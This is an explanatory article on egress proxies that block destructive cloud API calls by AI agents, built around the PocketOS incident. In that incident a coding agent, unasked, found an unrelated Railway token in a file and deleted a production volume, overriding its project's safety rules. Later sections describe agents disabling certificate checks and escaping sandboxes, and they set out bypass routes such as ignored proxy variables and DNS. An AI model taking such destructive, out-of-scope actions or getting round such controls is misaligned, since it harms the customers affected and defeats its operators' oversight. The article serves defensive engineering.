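# Egress proxies that block destructive API calls by AI agents

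## The Railway database deletion and the proposal it prompted

An egress proxy is a server that a group of computers must send their outgoing requests through, and it can refuse to pass a request on. Companies have long used them to control which websites and services their machines can reach. A newer, narrower use is to restrict AI agents, which are language models that run commands and call outside services on a person's behalf. An agent often works on a machine that also holds keys to a company's cloud account, and with one of those keys it can delete a production database, the live one customers depend on, in a single valid request. An egress proxy can read the agent's requests before they leave and block a short list of destructive ones, roughly those whose effects nobody can undo in time, while letting everything else through.

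The proposal took its present form after an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026.

### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental operators, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The company kept its production database with Railway, a cloud provider. Most of the public detail about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long and angry post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

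According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch (Crane does not explain what failed to match). Without being asked to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk where a service stores its data.

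To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token so that PocketOS could use Railway's command-line tool to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held production data. Railway's server deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane said the whole episode took nine seconds.

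Railway does not dispute any of this. Its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reproduced the same request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agreed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine. The agent's motive is less clear. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and many newspapers quoted this as a confession. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software failure, objected that a language model asked to account for itself produces a plausible text from whatever is in its context, including the rules it broke. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* carries a similar caution. Although the explanation is weak evidence, this matters little for a proxy, because a proxy checks requests and the evidence of the request is solid.

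The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume, and he quoted a line from its documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Railway had published that warning by December 2024. Abdelwahab said instead that the deletion had cascaded to the backups in Railway's data model, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also held separate "disaster backups" offsite. Either way, the newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself that weekend was three months old.

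Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup and spent the day helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, like some other reports, describes a 30-hour outage, but the "30+ hours" in Crane's post is the time that had passed when he wrote it, with Railway still unable to tell him whether it could recover anything. His customers were by then working again, with three months of data missing. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Cooper's team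 took 30 minutes to restore it once Cooper and Crane were in touch.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane placed the failure on a Friday afternoon and called 23 April the day before the incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Other published dates differ by a day because Crane wrote on the Saturday about "yesterday afternoon". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", although 25 April was a Saturday. Leib dated Crane's post to 25 April but called the Sunday the day after the incident, which would move the deletion to Saturday.

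### The request, taken apart

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a program can send to a service to do what a person would do on its website. The program sends its token with each request, and the service checks it. Anyone who holds the token has all the powers that go with it. Railway's server therefore treated the agent's request, as Abdelwahab put it, the way it would have treated a command from a person or a deployment script.

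A web request has a method, an address, some headers and usually a body. The method is a single word such as GET, POST or DELETE. In the PocketOS case the method was POST, the address was that of Railway's API, a header carried the token, and the body contained this:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

That line is written in GraphQL, a language for making API requests. A GraphQL operation that reads data is called a query, and one that changes data is called a mutation. `volumeDelete` is a root field, or top-level entry in the operation, and each root field in a mutation specifies an action for the server to run. The long identifier specifies which volume to delete but does not show whether it belongs to staging or production, so even a person reading the line could not tell.

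Railway's developer documentation, *Public API*, includes a harmless query, `query { me { name email } }`, which returns the account holder's name and email address. It goes to the same URL as the deletion, with the same method and the same kind of header, and differs only in the body.

Many other providers use REST, an older style of API in which each kind of object has its own address and the HTTP method specifies what to do with it. To delete a volume, a program would typically send a DELETE request to an address ending in something like `/volumes/12345`. The cloud provider Akamai has a REST API, and its *Delete a volume* page documents deletion as a separate operation and warns that it can't be undone. The caller's token must have a specific permission to read and write volumes.

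A filter that checks only a request's method and address can identify a REST deletion. It cannot distinguish a request for an email address from a database deletion on Railway, because both are POSTs to the same GraphQL address, so it would have to block all of Railway's API or none of it. To block `volumeDelete` but allow `me`, a proxy has to read the GraphQL in the request body.

### Two accounts of the token

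Crane and Railway disagreed about what the token should have been able to do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", referring to the Unix account with unrestricted access. He added that there was no warning on the page where he created the token that a token for domain work could also delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

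Abdelwahab replied for Railway the following Tuesday, writing that the company had four layers of credentials and that this token belonged to the broadest. Three are API tokens that a customer creates in the dashboard. The fourth uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an outside application limited access to an account. The table's middle column follows Railway's descriptions, and the right-hand column applies them to the PocketOS request.

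| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the one the agent found) | Everything the account holder can reach, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes if Crane had made it for production, no if for staging |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user granted to the application | Depends on the grant |

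Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, so Crane's claim about "every token" is wrong. But Abdelwahab conceded that the token page did not make clear which scope to pick, and that the easiest choice was a token with more access than the job required.

A Daily WTF writer who had never used Railway went through the steps of creating a project token. The token's scope depended on where in the dashboard he created it, the page offered no choice of permissions, and even the narrowest token could do anything within its one environment. This is the part of Crane's complaint that holds up. PocketOS wanted a token to manage domains for its live services, so the token had to reach production, and any of Railway's own API tokens that could edit a production domain could also delete a production volume. A more careful customer would have kept staging and production apart and would not have left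 the token in a stray file, but still could not have created a token limited to managing domains.

### What Railway changed

The speed and finality of `volumeDelete` were publicly known before the incident. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had used the same mutation to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the mutation deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. The next day, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the deletion among the ordinary volume operations, with a one-line warning that it is permanent. Cooper and Abdelwahab later described the agent's route as a "legacy" endpoint, which is hard to reconcile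 with that page.

The forum case also suggests that customers may not always be able to rely on a provider's disaster backups. Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a post that drew millions of views, using copies that PocketOS did not control and had not known it could count on. Nobody in the earlier forum thread offered to restore antjanlaban's data.

In the week of the incident report, Railway changed the mutation so that API deletions are soft deletes. Railway takes the volume out of use but keeps it for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, presents this as bringing the API into line with the dashboard. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups, and Abdelwahab promised to review the token page.

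This repair would probably have been enough for the PocketOS request. Crane knew of the loss within minutes, and with a 48-hour window he could have recovered the volume that Friday. But the repair is limited. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* having accidentally replaced a database volume. In its reply, Railway described the grace period for deleted volumes and treated wiped volumes as a different case. In August 2026, Railway still warned database users that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The tokens had not changed either. In its guide for AI agents that month, Railway listed the same account, workspace and project tokens and advised choosing the narrowest one that does the job.

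Railway's longer-term answer is to move agents away from the raw API. It offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects to share, and the agent gets short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab wrote that this means an agent using the server cannot go rogue. That may hold for an agent with no other access, but the PocketOS agent had a command line and a token, and it wrote its own request with curl, a standard program for sending web requests. The MCP server's tools would not restrain an agent that can do the same.

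### The proposal

The agent deleted the volume despite safety rules that Crane had written into his project's configuration and others in Cursor's own instructions to the model. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice, and that enforcement has to happen in the token system, at the API gateway, or in the code that carries out deletions. He also wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. The Daily WTF was sceptical of the confirmation because most cloud APIs treat valid credentials as sufficient proof of intent. It favoured well-guarded keys with narrow permissions.

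Apart from guarding keys, all of these are up to the provider. A customer who cannot get a narrower token can only wait or build something on its own side of the connection. In a comment thread on a site for software developers, one practitioner argued that no single layer solves the problem, so a team should use several. The team should use scoped tokens where the vendor offers them, as Cloudflare does with tokens that a customer can limit to certain actions and objects. It should also keep backups where the same mistake cannot reach them, such as a database export in a separate account, since snapshots at the same vendor may vanish with the original. Where neither is available, the team should send the agent's traffic through an egress proxy with a deny-list, which blocks listed destructive mutations and allows everything else. In the practitioner's view, Railway's delayed delete patches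 one endpoint, and the proxy is the better stopgap until scoped tokens arrive.

Taken literally, the words "where neither is available" are odd, because almost any team can copy its database to a second account. The proposal makes more sense as a substitute for the missing token scopes. An outside backup limits the damage from a deletion, but restoring it takes time and loses whatever customers entered since the last copy, whereas a working proxy prevents the deletion.

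This is one practitioner's opinion, given in answer to another developer's questions. The practitioner described no trial, gave no count of blocked calls and cited no disaster that a proxy had prevented. The case for the idea so far rests on how well it fits the one request whose text both sides published. If the agent's curl command could have reached Railway only through a proxy with `volumeDelete` on its deny-list, the proxy would have read the body of the agent's POST, found `volumeDelete` as the root field of a mutation, and refused the request. Railway would never have received it, so the breadth of the token would not have mattered.

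## Which API calls count as destructive

In hindsight, `volumeDelete` clearly should have been on PocketOS's deny-list. A team writing its list in advance has to go through dozens of a provider's operations and decide which to refuse, and if it refuses too many, the agent can't do its job.

An API call is destructive if the customer who owns the token cannot restore the earlier state within an acceptable time afterward. The test concerns the customer's ability to restore that state, not that of the agent that sent the request or the provider that received it. To apply it, a team has to know who can undo the call, how long they have, and what copy they would restore from.

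### Who can undo it, how soon, and from what copy

The definition counts only recovery that the customer can do alone, so Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data does not qualify. If a provider's help counted, hardly any call would be classed as destructive until a provider refused to help.

Even a self-service undo may be open to only a few people. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's bot explained that a deleted volume stays frozen for 48 hours and is recovered through a link emailed to the workspace's admins. The customer had tried to reattach the volume instead, and lost some development data. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window*, posted in July 2026, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported that no such email had arrived about 15 minutes after they deleted a production volume. An undo that depends on one email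 gives weaker protection than one the team can run from its own dashboard.

Somebody has to notice the loss before the provider discards the data, and the restoration has to finish before the outage does serious harm. The storage company NetApp keeps certain deleted volumes in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. If an agent deletes one at six on a Friday evening, it may be permanently gone by six on Saturday morning. With Railway's 48-hour window, the team would have until Sunday evening. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, an owner can restore a deleted project for 30 days, but some services inside it, including Cloud Storage, might delete their data sooner.

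A backup keeps a deletion from being destructive only if it survives the call and is recent enough to use. Railway tells Postgres users that its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that they should make separate database exports for that case. Railway's *Backups* adds that customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment, so deleting the environment also removes the only place to restore it. Deleting a live database is still destructive even if an external export from last night exists, because the export lacks the data added since then.

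A single call can delete both recoverable and unrecoverable data. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) asked Railway in June 2026 to restore a deleted project that served live Shopify merchants. The customer could rebuild the code and environment variables from Git, but the project's volume held the only copy of the merchants' records.

### Changes, costs and permissions

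An agent on a cloud platform mostly makes changes that the team can reverse by restoring the old value. For example, it deploys new code, renames a service or points a domain at another port. These calls can cause an outage, sometimes a bad one, but they are not destructive as long as someone knows the old value.

Expensive calls need a different control. If an agent starts a hundred large servers, the team can shut them down in minutes, but the provider may not refund the bill. The bill grows with the number of servers and the hours they run, rather than coming from any single call, so a spending limit or a quota controls this cost better than a ban on creating servers.

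An API accepts or rejects a call based on the caller's permissions, which indicate little about the call's consequences. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 reported that Railway accepted calls to create throwaway services but rejected every call to delete them. A Railway employee replied that the token must have come from an OAuth login without an admin scope, and that an ordinary personal token would have bypassed the check. Railway therefore blocked harmless deletions, while PocketOS's token had full permission to delete a production database.

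### Why the HTTP method is a poor guide

Blocking every DELETE request and allowing the rest does not reliably stop destructive calls, because an HTTP method does not indicate whether a call's effects can be undone. RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), which defines the methods, classifies them by two other properties, safety and idempotence.

A method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client does not ask for any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. The safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE, but POST is not. Idempotence matters when a program loses its connection and has to decide whether to retry a request. It does not make the request harmless, because a single DELETE can still remove a volume.

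Under RFC 9110, a DELETE request asks the server to remove the link between a URL and what it provides, but the server does not have to erase the underlying data. Google Cloud's API uses DELETE to shut down a project, which the owner can restore for 30 days, while Akamai's uses it to delete a volume permanently. According to Northflank's *Delete service*, a DELETE call that removes a service from that hosting platform also removes the volumes attached to it if the URL sets `delete_child_objects` to true.

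PUT and POST can do as much harm as DELETE. Amazon's file storage service, S3, uses PUT to upload an object, and the upload replaces any existing object with the same name. S3 keeps the old version only if the customer has turned on versioning. With versioning on, a plain DELETE only hides the object behind a marker that the customer can remove.

Several of Amazon's older services use what it calls the Query protocol, in which the caller sends form fields to one address and a field called `Action` specifies what to do. A request to delete a disk in EC2, Amazon's server rental service, has a body like this:

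```
Action=DeleteVolume&VolumeId=vol-0abc...&Version=2016-11-15
```

An EC2 request to delete a disk becomes a request to list disks if the caller replaces `DeleteVolume` with `DescribeVolumes` and leaves out the volume's identifier. EC2 also accepts the action name and identifier in the URL of a GET request. Under RFC 9110, server owners must not allow unsafe actions through a safe method such as GET, but a proxy can't assume that every API follows this rule. Whether `DeleteVolume` is destructive also depends on the customer's account, because a customer can restore a deleted disk only if the account had a rule to retain it (AWS, *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*).

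Google Cloud's APIs mostly follow REST, but actions that fit none of the usual methods get custom methods, which add a verb after a colon in the address and mostly use POST. For example, shutting down a project uses DELETE, and a POST to the project's address with `:undelete` at the end restores it. A POST to the address of a table in Bigtable, Google's large-scale database, with `:dropRowRange` at the end permanently erases rows, and a field in the request body can make it erase every row. A filter that blocked DELETE and allowed POST would therefore let through the permanent erasure while stopping the recoverable shutdown.

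Railway's GraphQL API uses POST even for reads, and its documentation describes mutations as the equivalent of POST, PUT or DELETE. The HTTP method is therefore at best a hint about which calls to check first.

### Hard cases

**A deletion with a 48-hour undo** is destructive for a team that might not notice it for three days, but recoverable for a team with somebody on call all weekend. The team also has to check whether the agent's token allows it to end the undo period early. Roboflow, a platform for training image-recognition models, moves deleted projects to a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately, according to *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. If the API also allows this, the proxy should block the call that empties the trash and can let the agent keep deleting projects.

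Overwriting a configuration can destroy the old value, because the server usually keeps no copy. A team that keeps its settings in Git can restore them in minutes, but a password that existed only as a variable on the server is lost. Blocking all configuration changes would make most agents useless, so it is better to keep a copy of the settings and leave the call off the list of destructive calls.

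Shortening a backup's retention removes no live data, but it may delete the copy that makes some other call recoverable. In RDS, Amazon's managed database service, setting the retention period of automated backups to zero turns them off and deletes the existing ones. Those backups can't be recovered, so the call counts as destructive under the definition. The same action, `ModifyDBInstance`, also resizes databases, so a proxy that blocks by action name alone would have to block both.

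**Switching off deletion protection** is not destructive, because it deletes nothing and another call can switch the protection back on. Many providers let customers mark an object so that the server refuses to delete it. Honeycomb, an observability service whose API deletes environments irreversibly, is one of them. If the deletion call is on the deny-list, the proxy will still block it. The call that switches off protection may be worth blocking only where the agent could delete the object by a route that the proxy doesn't see.

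**Rotating an access key** permanently cancels the old secret and issues a new one. The team regains access by distributing the new secret, which takes a minute if one program uses the key and weeks if the key is built into devices in customers' homes. Rotating an encryption key normally keeps the old key available for reading old data. Destroying an encryption key is more serious because it makes everything encrypted with that key unreadable, so any list of destructive calls should include it.

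**Tearing down a preview environment.** A preview environment is a temporary copy of an application that a team creates to test one proposed change. In *Railway GraphQL API does not correctly delete environment*, jose-lico describes a team that creates one for each pull request through Railway's API and destroys it when the request closes. Nothing of value is lost, because the team can rebuild the environment. But the same mutation would delete production, and it contains only an identifier. Whether the operation is destructive depends on its target, so a list that matches operations by name can't distinguish the two cases.

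### Drawing up a first list

The work starts with a full list of operations. A GraphQL API has a schema, a formal description of everything a caller can ask for, and many servers will return it on request. This query asks for the name and description of every mutation:

```
{ __schema { mutationType { fields { name description } } } }
```

For a REST API, the equivalent is the provider's published specification or its reference pages. The guides are a weaker starting point because they give examples and leave out some operations. For instance, Railway's page on volumes has no operation for wiping a volume, but its backup page has a warning about what wiping does.

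Searching for words like "delete" does not find every destructive call. Docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.7.0*, a public listing of the source code of Railway's command-line tool, contains 44 mutation files, nine of which have Delete, Destroy or Remove in their names. A search for those words misses BucketCredentialsReset and would also miss `egressGatewayAssociationsClear`, which appears in *Railway GraphQL Collection*, jason-tan-swe's third-party copy of Railway's schema. The deny-list needs root fields, because a client can give its own operations any name, and file names do not always match root fields. In Docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.6.1*, the code for VolumeAttach and VolumeDetach reads its result from the same field, `volume_instance_update`, so both apparently run the same root field with different values.

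Next, the team marks the mutations that can't be undone. It checks whether each mutation has an opposite operation, such as attach for detach, or a documented grace period. The schema's descriptions rarely help. For example, the one for `environmentDelete` is "Deletes an environment." The environment object has a `deletedAt` field, which suggests that Railway keeps some record of deleted environments but doesn't show that they can be restored. If the documentation is missing or contradictory, the team can create a throwaway project, put a file on a volume, send the mutation and try to recover the file. Until someone has run this test, it is safer to assume the mutation can't be undone.

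The team then ranks the marked operations by how much damage they can do. Removing a whole project ranks above removing a single volume, and removing customer data ranks above removing a program the team can redeploy. The highest-ranked operations form the first list, which should be short enough that someone can explain every entry.

### The procedure applied to Railway

A Railway project contains environments, which contain services and their volumes, so deleting a project has the widest effect. Sources disagree about whether a customer can undo it. Railway (2025) announced a 48-hour delay before a project is deleted, during which the customer can cancel. After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab repeated this and wrote that all API deletes now had the same delay. But Railway's *Manage Projects with the Public API* and the reference page for its command-line tool still warn that deleting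 a project cannot be undone.

The case of whoszsubham suggests that the warning is right. That customer deleted the project with the command-line tool seven weeks after the changelog announced the new delay. According to an unsigned reply in the thread, written in Railway's voice, deletions through the tool or the API were immediate and permanent, and only deletions through the dashboard were delayed by 48 hours. The reply added that the volume was already marked as deleted, that no backups were configured, and that there was only a small chance the storage team could still find the data.

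The safe assumption is that deleting a project through the API is final. The reply is harder to accept for volumes, because Railway's changelog describes the new delay for `volumeDelete` and an employee confirmed it on the support forum. The changelog mentions only volumes, so Abdelwahab's "all deletes" was probably too broad.

Railway may also have two ways to delete a project. In *Is it possible to delete a project with Railway CLI?*, infomiho cleans up after automated tests with a mutation called `projectDelete`, and version 5.7.0 of the command-line tool has a file named ProjectScheduleDelete. If that file is for scheduling deletions that the customer can cancel, a team could block `projectDelete` and let the agent use the scheduled version. The team should first test that it can cancel a scheduled deletion.

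Railway's *Manage Environments with the Public API* warns that deleting an environment also deletes all its deployments, and mentions no undo. Railway's *Manage Services with the Public API* lists service deletion without comment. Railway's bot told elsamky that deleted services get a 48-hour grace period, like projects and volumes. It did not distinguish deletions made in the dashboard from those made through the API, though for projects the grace period seems to depend on which is used. The bot also said that customers on Hobby, the cheapest paid plan, can roll back to a removed deployment for 72 hours.

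Restoring a backup can be destructive, because on many systems it overwrites the current data. On Railway, restoring from the dashboard creates a new volume and keeps the previous one, unmounted, in the project. If the API does the same, someone who restores the wrong backup can switch back.

| Operation | Way back for the customer | On the first list? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a project | 48 hours from the dashboard, apparently none through the API | Yes |
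| Delete an environment | None documented | Yes |
| Delete a volume | 48 hours since May 2026, though the API guide still calls it permanent | Yes for most teams |
| Delete a service | None in the API guide, 48 hours according to the bot | Yes until tested |
| Delete a backup | None documented | Yes |
| Restore a backup | Switch back to the previous volume | No |
| Detach a volume | Attach it again | No |
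| Rename a volume or change its mount path | Set the old value again | No |
| Remove a deployment | Roll back, within 72 hours on the Hobby plan | No |

Volume deletion is the most borderline case. Railway now keeps deleted data for two days, so a team that monitors its service around the clock could reasonably take volume deletion off the list. A small company like PocketOS should probably keep it on, because the service loses its database as soon as the volume is deleted, and the agent seldom has a good reason to delete one.

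One published operation, Railway's commit of staged changes, does not fit the table. Railway can collect changes to an environment and apply them together when someone commits them, and Abdelwahab's examples of staged changes include removing a database. A commit might therefore alter one variable or remove the production database, under the same operation name. Blocking it would also block ordinary configuration work, so a first list would leave it out, and the team would have to accept that a commit could still remove a database.

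None of the five remaining entries would have interfered with PocketOS's work on its domains. The team should date the list and recheck it when the provider changes its API, as Railway did with `volumeDelete`.

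## Routing every agent call through the proxy

A deny-list cannot block a request that the proxy never receives or cannot read. For the list to work, the agent's machine must have no other route out, the proxy must be able to decrypt the agent's traffic, and all traffic must stop when the proxy is down. Teams usually arrange this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine whose network connections they control from outside.

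### Closing the other routes

The easiest way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to set two environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Most programs that make web requests send them to the address in these variables, but this is only a convention. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw's description of the setup at V7, an AI company, shows that a few lines of Python can open a connection without consulting the variables. The agent can also change them. Even an agent that isn't trying to escape may retry without the proxy after getting an error from it.

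simedw next tried a network in Docker, a program that runs containers. The network had no route to the internet, and only the proxy was also connected to one that did. This stops direct connections to outside servers but leaves smaller gaps. The agent can still look up domain names through Docker's own DNS service, and such lookups can carry data out. It may also be able to reach services on the host machine, and firewall rules written for IPv4 addresses do not apply to IPv6 traffic.

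V7's production setup therefore adds firewall rules that accept connections only to the proxy's address and port and drop everything else, including DNS lookups. The proxy looks up the provider's address itself. V7 still sets the proxy variables, but only so that ordinary programs find the proxy without further configuration. The setup assumes that the agent has no administrator rights over the network and so cannot change the rules.

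CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, published a similar design. NGINX, a web server, acts as the proxy, and rules in iptables, a Linux firewall tool, drop any outbound traffic that bypasses it. The designer tried it on a single machine with an agent called OpenClaw and blocked every site except nginx.org and duckduckgo.com. The example rule allows or blocks whole sites, so it could not block only `volumeDelete` calls.

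OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, can remove the network instead of filtering it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an agent's container under Docker has no networking, only a private channel to a trusted process that runs the proxy, and a virtual machine gets no network device. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, OpenShell instead depends on a network policy that the cluster's networking software has to enforce. NVIDIA tells operators to check that it does, because an unenforced policy leaves direct connections open.

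OpenShell also lets only named programs reach each permitted destination. A team could allow Railway's command-line tool to reach the API but block curl, which the PocketOS agent used. This check is useful, but it does not replace the deny-list, because the command-line tool can also delete things.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a research system that controls network traffic in two layers. When a program asks the operating system's kernel to open a network connection, the system intercepts the request and allows only connections to the machine itself or to the proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and passes on its method, address and body for a decision. Fixed rules decide the common cases, and a language model judges the rest by whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

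AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. This is encouraging for the whole system, but AgentBouncer also controls files and processes, so the figure does not measure the proxy's contribution alone. A team that wants a short deny-list would not need a language model in the second layer.

All these designs depend on the sandbox containing the agent. Red Hat (2026) pointed out that OpenShell's proxy and the agent share a kernel, so an attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory can defeat all of OpenShell's controls at once. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) recounts tests in July 2026 in which agents reached systems outside their sandboxes.

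### Decrypting the traffic

Almost all cloud APIs use HTTPS, which encrypts each request with the TLS protocol. Normally a program asks the proxy for a tunnel to a host and then exchanges encrypted data through it, so the proxy learns the host and port but not the contents. A tunnel to Railway that carries a harmless query therefore looks the same to the proxy as one that carries `volumeDelete`.

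To read the request, the proxy has to stand in for the provider. A program using TLS checks that the server's certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, or CA, that the program trusts. The team creates its own CA and installs the CA's public certificate in the sandbox. When the agent connects to Railway, the following happens:

1. The proxy generates a certificate in the name of Railway's API host and signs it with the team's CA.
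2. The agent's program accepts the certificate and sends its request, encrypted so that the proxy can decrypt it.
3. The proxy reads the request and applies its rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to Railway and forwards it.

Every program must trust the new CA, but Python's requests library, Node.js, curl and others each look for trusted certificates in their own way, so V7 sets five variables to cover them. If the team misses one, some program will report a TLS error. simedw warns that agents readily "fix" this error by switching off certificate checks. This may not get the agent past the proxy, but the agent can also end up disabling checks in the code it writes, which would make a real product less secure. Other programs accept only a particular certificate and may reject the proxy's certificate whatever the team does.

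The CA's private key also needs protection. Anyone who steals it and can redirect the sandbox's traffic can impersonate any website to the agent. The agent software Hermes creates a CA that lasts ten years and that the user has to replace by hand, according to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox, so a leaked key would be useful for a much shorter time.

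A team should also check what its product does by default. Permit's *HTTP Egress Proxy* leaves HTTPS traffic encrypted unless the team turns on an intercept mode, so its ordinary rules can only select domains. OpenShell decrypts traffic by default, but it applies no rules to individual requests until the team declares a protocol for the destination, such as `rest` or `graphql`. With either product, a team that only entered Railway's address would have a working proxy that let `volumeDelete` through.

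OpenShell can also skip decryption for a chosen destination. Some providers require this because they identify the customer by a certificate on the customer's own machine, and the check fails if the proxy makes the connection instead. Without decryption, the proxy cannot apply a deny-list to calls to that provider.

### When the proxy is down

A control fails closed if it stops traffic when it breaks down, and fails open if it lets traffic pass unchecked. Failing closed takes little extra work when the firewall lets the agent connect only to the proxy. If V7's proxy crashes, the agent can't connect to anything, including its language model, unless the model runs locally, so it stops working until somebody restarts the proxy. Most teams can accept this downtime because the agent can't delete a database while it is stopped.

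A sandbox may start before its proxy does, so by default Hermes refuses to start a Docker sandbox if the user has enabled the proxy but it is not running. Users can turn off this check with the `enforce_on_docker` setting. Hermes then starts the sandbox with the real credentials and a direct connection instead, and logs a warning. Nous Research offers the setting for migrations and testing, but a developer might also use it to get a stuck agent running and then forget to change it back.

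A running proxy can also have a broken set of rules or be unable to read a request. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes cautious defaults for both cases. If a policy file on disk fails validation, OpenShell falls back to a restrictive policy. If a destination uses credentials that OpenShell manages, OpenShell blocks any traffic there that it cannot inspect, unless an operator has explicitly made an exception.

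The simplest test of the routing is to stop the proxy and send a harmless request from inside the sandbox. The request should fail. The team should repeat the test with a program that ignores the proxy variables, since curl might fail only because it is still trying to connect to the stopped proxy.

### Keeping the real token out of the sandbox

Once the proxy can decrypt requests, it can also supply the API token. This is called credential injection, and it means that the agent never holds the real token. The team keeps the real one on the proxy's side and gives the sandbox a placeholder. A call then goes like this:

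1. The agent's program reads the placeholder from the usual environment variable and puts it in the request's `Authorization` header, as it would with a real token.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and checks the destination and the operation against its rules.
3. If the rules allow the call, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider, which sees an ordinary authenticated call.

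Railway rejects the placeholder if the agent sends it directly instead of through the proxy, so printing it in a log or committing it to a public repository doesn't expose a working token. OpenShell also ties each placeholder to a host, port and path. If a request carries the placeholder to a different destination, OpenShell returns an error instead of inserting the real token. Permit tries to remove the injected token from the provider's responses, in case an API repeats it.

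Injection leaves the real token's permissions unchanged, so only the proxy's rules prevent the agent from deleting things with it. Injection also does not cover a token that the agent finds elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS. Forcing every call through the proxy covers that case, because the deny-list then applies whichever token a request carries.

Proxies differ in how they handle a token that the agent has found. V7's proxy rewrites the authentication headers on outgoing requests, so the team's chosen token should replace the one the agent found. Hermes's proxy replaces only placeholders it recognizes, so a found token would presumably reach any permitted host unchanged.

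Hermes also shows why injection is a poor substitute for a forced route. It relies on the proxy variables to direct traffic, and Nous Research acknowledges that a program can bypass the proxy by opening its own connection. A placeholder would be useless on such a connection, but an agent that found a real token in a stray file could use it to delete the database. Nous Research therefore tells users not to mount files containing real provider credentials in the sandbox.

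### APIs that require signed requests

Replacing a placeholder works only if the request carries the secret itself. Requests to Amazon's cloud, AWS, instead carry a signature made under a scheme called Signature Version 4 (SigV4). The client computes a keyed hash of the method, the address, some of the headers and usually a hash of the body. It derives the key from the customer's secret key, the date, the region and the AWS service. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ.

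The signer therefore needs to know the request before it can sign, and AWS's signing library takes a description of the request as one of its two inputs. Aembit, a company that manages credentials for software, explains that the scheme ensures nobody has altered the request in transit or sent it a second time. This protects against an intruder on the network, but it also interferes with a proxy that has to alter requests. If the sandbox signs with a placeholder key, the request reaches the proxy with an invalid signature and no secret for the proxy to replace.

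The proxy has to re-sign the request. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* explains that OpenShell removes the signature made in the sandbox and computes a new one with the real AWS credentials. The team has to tell OpenShell which AWS service the request is for, and sometimes the region, because the signing key is derived from both.

Large uploads are harder to re-sign. OpenShell must hold the whole body in memory to include it in the signature, and it does this only for bodies up to 10 MiB. It can instead leave the body out of the signature and stream it. Some uploads come in separately signed chunks. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* warns that current AWS software sends chunked uploads to S3-style storage by default, and that Varlock's proxy cannot re-sign them until the user changes a setting.

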